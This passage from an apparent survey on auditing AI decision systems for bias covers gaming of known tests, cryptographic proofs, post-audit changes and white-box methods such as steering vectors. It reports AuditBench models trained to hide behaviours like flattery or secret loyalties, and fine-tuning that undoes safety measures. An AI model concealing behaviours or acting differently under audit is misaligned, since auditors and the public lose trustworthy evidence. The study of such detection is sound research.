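| Data and groups | Altered answers, known test | Altered answers, hidden test | Detection with 50 check queries, known test | Detection with 50 check queries, hidden test |
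|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates come from the formula above, not from catching altered answers in trial audits, and they probably overstate the benefit of hiding the test. In all seven settings, the number of altered answers for the hidden test matches what a company would need to remove its whole gap, while the number for the known test removes half. That assumption alone doubles the share of altered answers. The paper's theorem also proves only that a certain number of alterations is enough to pass with high probability, not that a company making fewer would fail.

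The hate speech result shows another weakness. The smaller language group made up only about 8% of the candidates, so a few altered answers had a large effect and were hard to find. Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets that represent the system's real users, with enough people from each group. Their method also needs a regulator that can make a company take part, and it can't stop a company from altering its answers to all the candidates.

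### Cryptographic proofs

A stronger defence is to make the company prove that its answers came from a particular model. It can do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The company first commits to a model by publishing a digest of it. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the model.

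Godinot and colleagues describe several versions of this idea. One proves that a company trained a decision tree under a fairness rule, and another certifies that a system is fair on the data it receives while in use. The second is especially valuable because a proof that covers only the answers given to auditors doesn't show that ordinary users get answers from the same model. Showing that requires proofs for the users' answers too.

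These methods need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also call them more intrusive than ordinary audits, and noted in 2025 that companies had not yet adopted them.

The model could also process encrypted queries, so that the company never sees the test cases. This would remove the need for an agreed set of candidates, but it is slow and often requires changes to the model. Special hardware can certify which program ran, if the auditor trusts the hardware's manufacturer.

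### Changes after the audit

A company can also pass an audit honestly and change its system later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large a gap could then appear even if every answer the auditor saw stayed the same. The gap can grow by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number the auditor checked, and s is the size of the larger group.

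Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. It could widen the gap from zero by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 approved women, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checked 400 applicants, the lender could still widen the gap to at least (1,000 − 400)/1,000, or 60 percentage points, without changing any decision the auditor had checked.

This is a worst case, because it assumes the company can change any decision separately. In experiments with two common types of model, Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the gaps but didn't eliminate them.

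A second audit would miss the change if it reused the same cases, but a few hundred new ones would easily reveal a gap of 60 points. So the auditor should draw new cases for each audit and submit some of them through ordinary accounts between audits, without telling the company when.

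## What access to a model's internals adds

The tests described so far use only a system's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers disagree about how often auditors need this access.

### The argument that queries are not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) first argue that auditors miss failures nobody thought to look for, because a language model accepts far more texts than anyone could submit and auditors rely on rules of thumb to decide which ones to try. An auditor who changed only race, for example, would have missed the lender's use of postcodes. This premise is hard to dispute, because even when tests are generated automatically to cover more inputs, the auditor still chooses what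 the generator may vary.

They also argue that black-box tests reveal little about why a system fails. If a screener accepts Daniel and rejects Danielle, the auditor knows that the name mattered but not which part of the model to repair. The developer can train the model on more pairs like this one, but that may not fix the underlying problem.

Varying a model's inputs can help explain its behaviour without access to its internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate odd behaviour in language models by editing prompts and running them again. Google's Gemma 3, for example, gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had probably caused it. The researchers also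 tested three tools that read activations, but none helped another AI predict the effects of such edits.

Access to a model's internals seems more useful for repairing a bias than for explaining it. Karvonen and Marks, whose realistic hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points, found the directions in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender. They then moved the activations for every résumé to the midpoint between the groups, which reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. They had found the directions using simple invented cases, but the repair also worked on real résumés, including ones in which the only hint of race was a college. The repair lowered the Gemma 3 models' scores on a general knowledge test by 1% to 3.7%.

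Casper and colleagues' other main concern is a model's worst-case behavior. Suppose a screener rejects anyone who mentions a particular women's rugby club. Ten thousand ordinary résumés might not mention the club once, and no finite number of queries can exclude such a rule without further assumptions. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail.

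The auditor can also check what information the model has. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If classifiers couldn't predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of harmless-looking conversations. But a better classifier might succeed, and the researchers accept that these methods are imperfect.

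The worst case matters less when an audit measures averages. An auditor can estimate a screener's selection rates from a random sample without finding every unusual rule it contains.

White-box tools have also had mixed results in experiments on finding hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to conceal behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Three black-box tools that generated many varied prompts raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and no white-box tool did as well. These black-box tools still required more than an ordinary chat window. One, for example, supplied the opening words of the model's answer and had the model continue.

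That study was not about demographic bias, but in *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted gender, age and racial biases in models that answered medical questions. One bias was to choose lower doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools they tried helped an AI auditor identify the racial bias. For the age bias, one of the tools made the auditor less successful than it was with black-box access alone.

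### The argument for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every audit should include at least black-box access, partly because queries test the finished model. They add that black-box tests work on any kind of model. An auditor could run the same paired test on a simple scoring formula and a language model, and repeat it after the developer replaces either one. Black-box tests also require less technical skill and reveal less about a company's trade secrets.

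Auditors can query a model to see the decisions people would receive, and many rules concern those decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, concerns selection rates, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for stronger access under that law once the auditor knows the makeup of the applicant pool. A screening model may represent an applicant's sex in its activations without using it to decide who gets an interview.

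The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not enough for every audit, and they cite Casper and colleagues' point that access to internals can reveal more about how to correct a problem. Casper and colleagues call greater access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor" and agree that queries are useful. Both papers hold that the amount of access should depend on the purpose of the audit.

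The two papers differ mainly over how much access auditors should normally have. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the accepted standard and give the public false confidence. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, because nobody can tailor a standard procedure to every system.

Cen and Alur also point out that an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on companies, which gives them a reason to volunteer more evidence.

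### Changing gender inside the model

A white-box test can change how a model represents a person's gender without changing any words in the input. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared this approach with ordinary paired tests. For a loan application, it works like this:

1. Give the model sentences that suggest gender to different degrees, and record its activations.
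2. Calculate the direction in which the activations move as the model's own probabilities shift from male to female words. This direction, scaled to a suitable length, is the steering vector.
3. Take an application with the gender marked "unknown", and remove any gender signal along that direction so that the application starts from a neutral point.
4. Add the steering vector multiplied by a number λ, which runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, and record the output each time.
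5. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

Suppose the activations for an application were just two numbers, 3 and 5, and only the first reflected gender. If neutral texts average 1 on that number, step 3 changes the 3 to a 1. With a steering vector of 2, step 4 then moves the first number from −1 to 3 as λ goes from −1 to 1, while the second stays at 5. If the chance of a "bad credit" rating falls steadily from 28% to 18% over that range, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ.

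Cyberey and colleagues used four tasks: judging defendants from something they had said, rating loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. They tested three small general-purpose models (Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen2.5) and, for the legal, loan and medical tasks, added a model specialised in that field. In admissions and medicine, both kinds of test mostly found differences of less than one percentage point. This is reassuring because a method that found bias everywhere could not distinguish biased models from unbiased ones.

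The loan task used 1,000 profiles from a German credit dataset. The ordinary paired test, which changed each profile's gender entry between "female" and "male", found a gap of only 0.69 points in Llama 3.1's predicted chance of bad credit. Steering suggested that the prediction depended on gender much more strongly than this.

To find out which result was closer to the truth, the researchers ran another black-box test. They removed the gender entry and inserted first names, sorted by the share of American babies with that name who were girls. These are the results for three of the models, where a negative number means that the model rated women as better credit risks than men:

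| Model | Gender stated | Most strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3 (finance model) | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Tests with names confirmed a bias that tests with the words "female" and "male" had mostly missed. For the finance model, the tests with those words had even suggested the opposite bias. This is the paper's best evidence that steering can reveal something about real inputs.

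The comparison has two weaknesses. The first two columns of numbers are gaps between women and men, but the steering score is the change per unit of λ, and the full range from masculine to feminine is two units. Llama's −5.11 therefore does not estimate the gap applicants would face. The confirmation also depends on using the most strongly gendered names. When the researchers included slightly less gendered names, Llama's gap shrank from 4.26 to 1.26 points. The most strongly gendered names may also differ in what they suggest about age or background.

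The results for defendants are harder to interpret. Steering towards the models' representation of Black speakers raised conviction rates in all four models, most of all in the legal model, Saul-7B. But describing the defendant as Black instead of white in the prompt lowered them by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more reliable because vectors from two datasets agreed on the direction of the bias. That agreement is only partial support, because the size of the bias varied: Saul-7B scored 19.7 with one vector and 4.6 with the other. A court that stated the defendant's race in the prompt would also see the opposite of what steering suggested.

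### Could steering create an unrealistic state?

Editing activations can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common editing methods often do this. The change is harmless if it does not affect the rest of the model. But it can activate pathways that normally stay inactive, and the resulting output may seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Grant, Han and colleagues did not test Cyberey and colleagues' exact method, but they did test one that also moves activations along an average difference between groups.

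To address this problem, Cyberey and colleagues scaled the steering vector using the middle part of the range they observed in ordinary sentences. They also checked that real inputs move the models' activations in the same direction. Names that American parents give more often to girls tended to move the activations further towards the feminine end, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.82.

They then measured how much of the variation in credit ratings came from other facts about the applicant, such as credit history. If steering had disrupted how the model used the rest of the application, these shares should have changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering changed them by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names.

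This evidence makes it unlikely that steering simply broke the models, but it doesn't show that a real application could produce every steered state. The researchers set the scale using sentences about people, not loan applications, and acknowledge that this scale may not suit the cases in an audit. They also shifted the activations for every word, including words about savings and housing, whose activations might change much less when a name changes. An auditor should therefore treat a steering result as a lead and look for a real input that produces the same bias, as the researchers did with names.

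### Which access answers which question

There are many levels of access between submitting queries and seeing everything:

| Access | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Does a name shift the model's preference without changing its decision? | How many real applicants lose out |
| Design of the system, without weights | Which stage of the process could produce a gap? | Whether there is a gap |
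| Records of the training process | Did the developer choose a risky goal or ignore a known problem? | How the finished model behaves |
| Training data | Which groups are missing or stereotyped? | How the finished model behaves |
| Fine-tuning (further training by the auditor) | Could a bias return when a customer adapts the model? | Whether the unadapted model shows it |
| Weights and activations | Does the model depend on gender in ways the test inputs missed? | Whether real inputs trigger that dependence |

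Output probabilities are probably the most useful addition to a paired test because they can reveal a bias too weak to change a decision, as in Tamkin and colleagues' audit of Claude 2.0. Suppose a screener always picks the likelier answer, and it gives "interview" a probability of 90% for Daniel and 60% for Danielle. Both get interviews, but a slightly weaker candidate named Danielle might not.

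Training records can reveal a problem that queries would take much longer to find. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about the weighting early, though the formula alone would not have shown what users received.

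Fine-tuning matters because customers often adapt a model before using it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor could train a copy of a screener on an employer's past hiring decisions, then repeat the paired tests.

Papers label these levels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning in white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts it under "grey-box" access, meaning limited access to internals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it under "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to a system's logs and prompts but not its internals. An audit report should therefore list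 exactly what the auditor could see and do.

Companies rarely grant outsiders more than black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. They have good reasons to protect their weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can use white-box methods without taking a copy. The auditor could work at the company's offices or send code for the company to run on its own servers. Sending code would suit Cyberey and colleagues' test, because the auditor needs only the outputs at each value of λ. The company would still have to show that it ran the code on the model its customers use.
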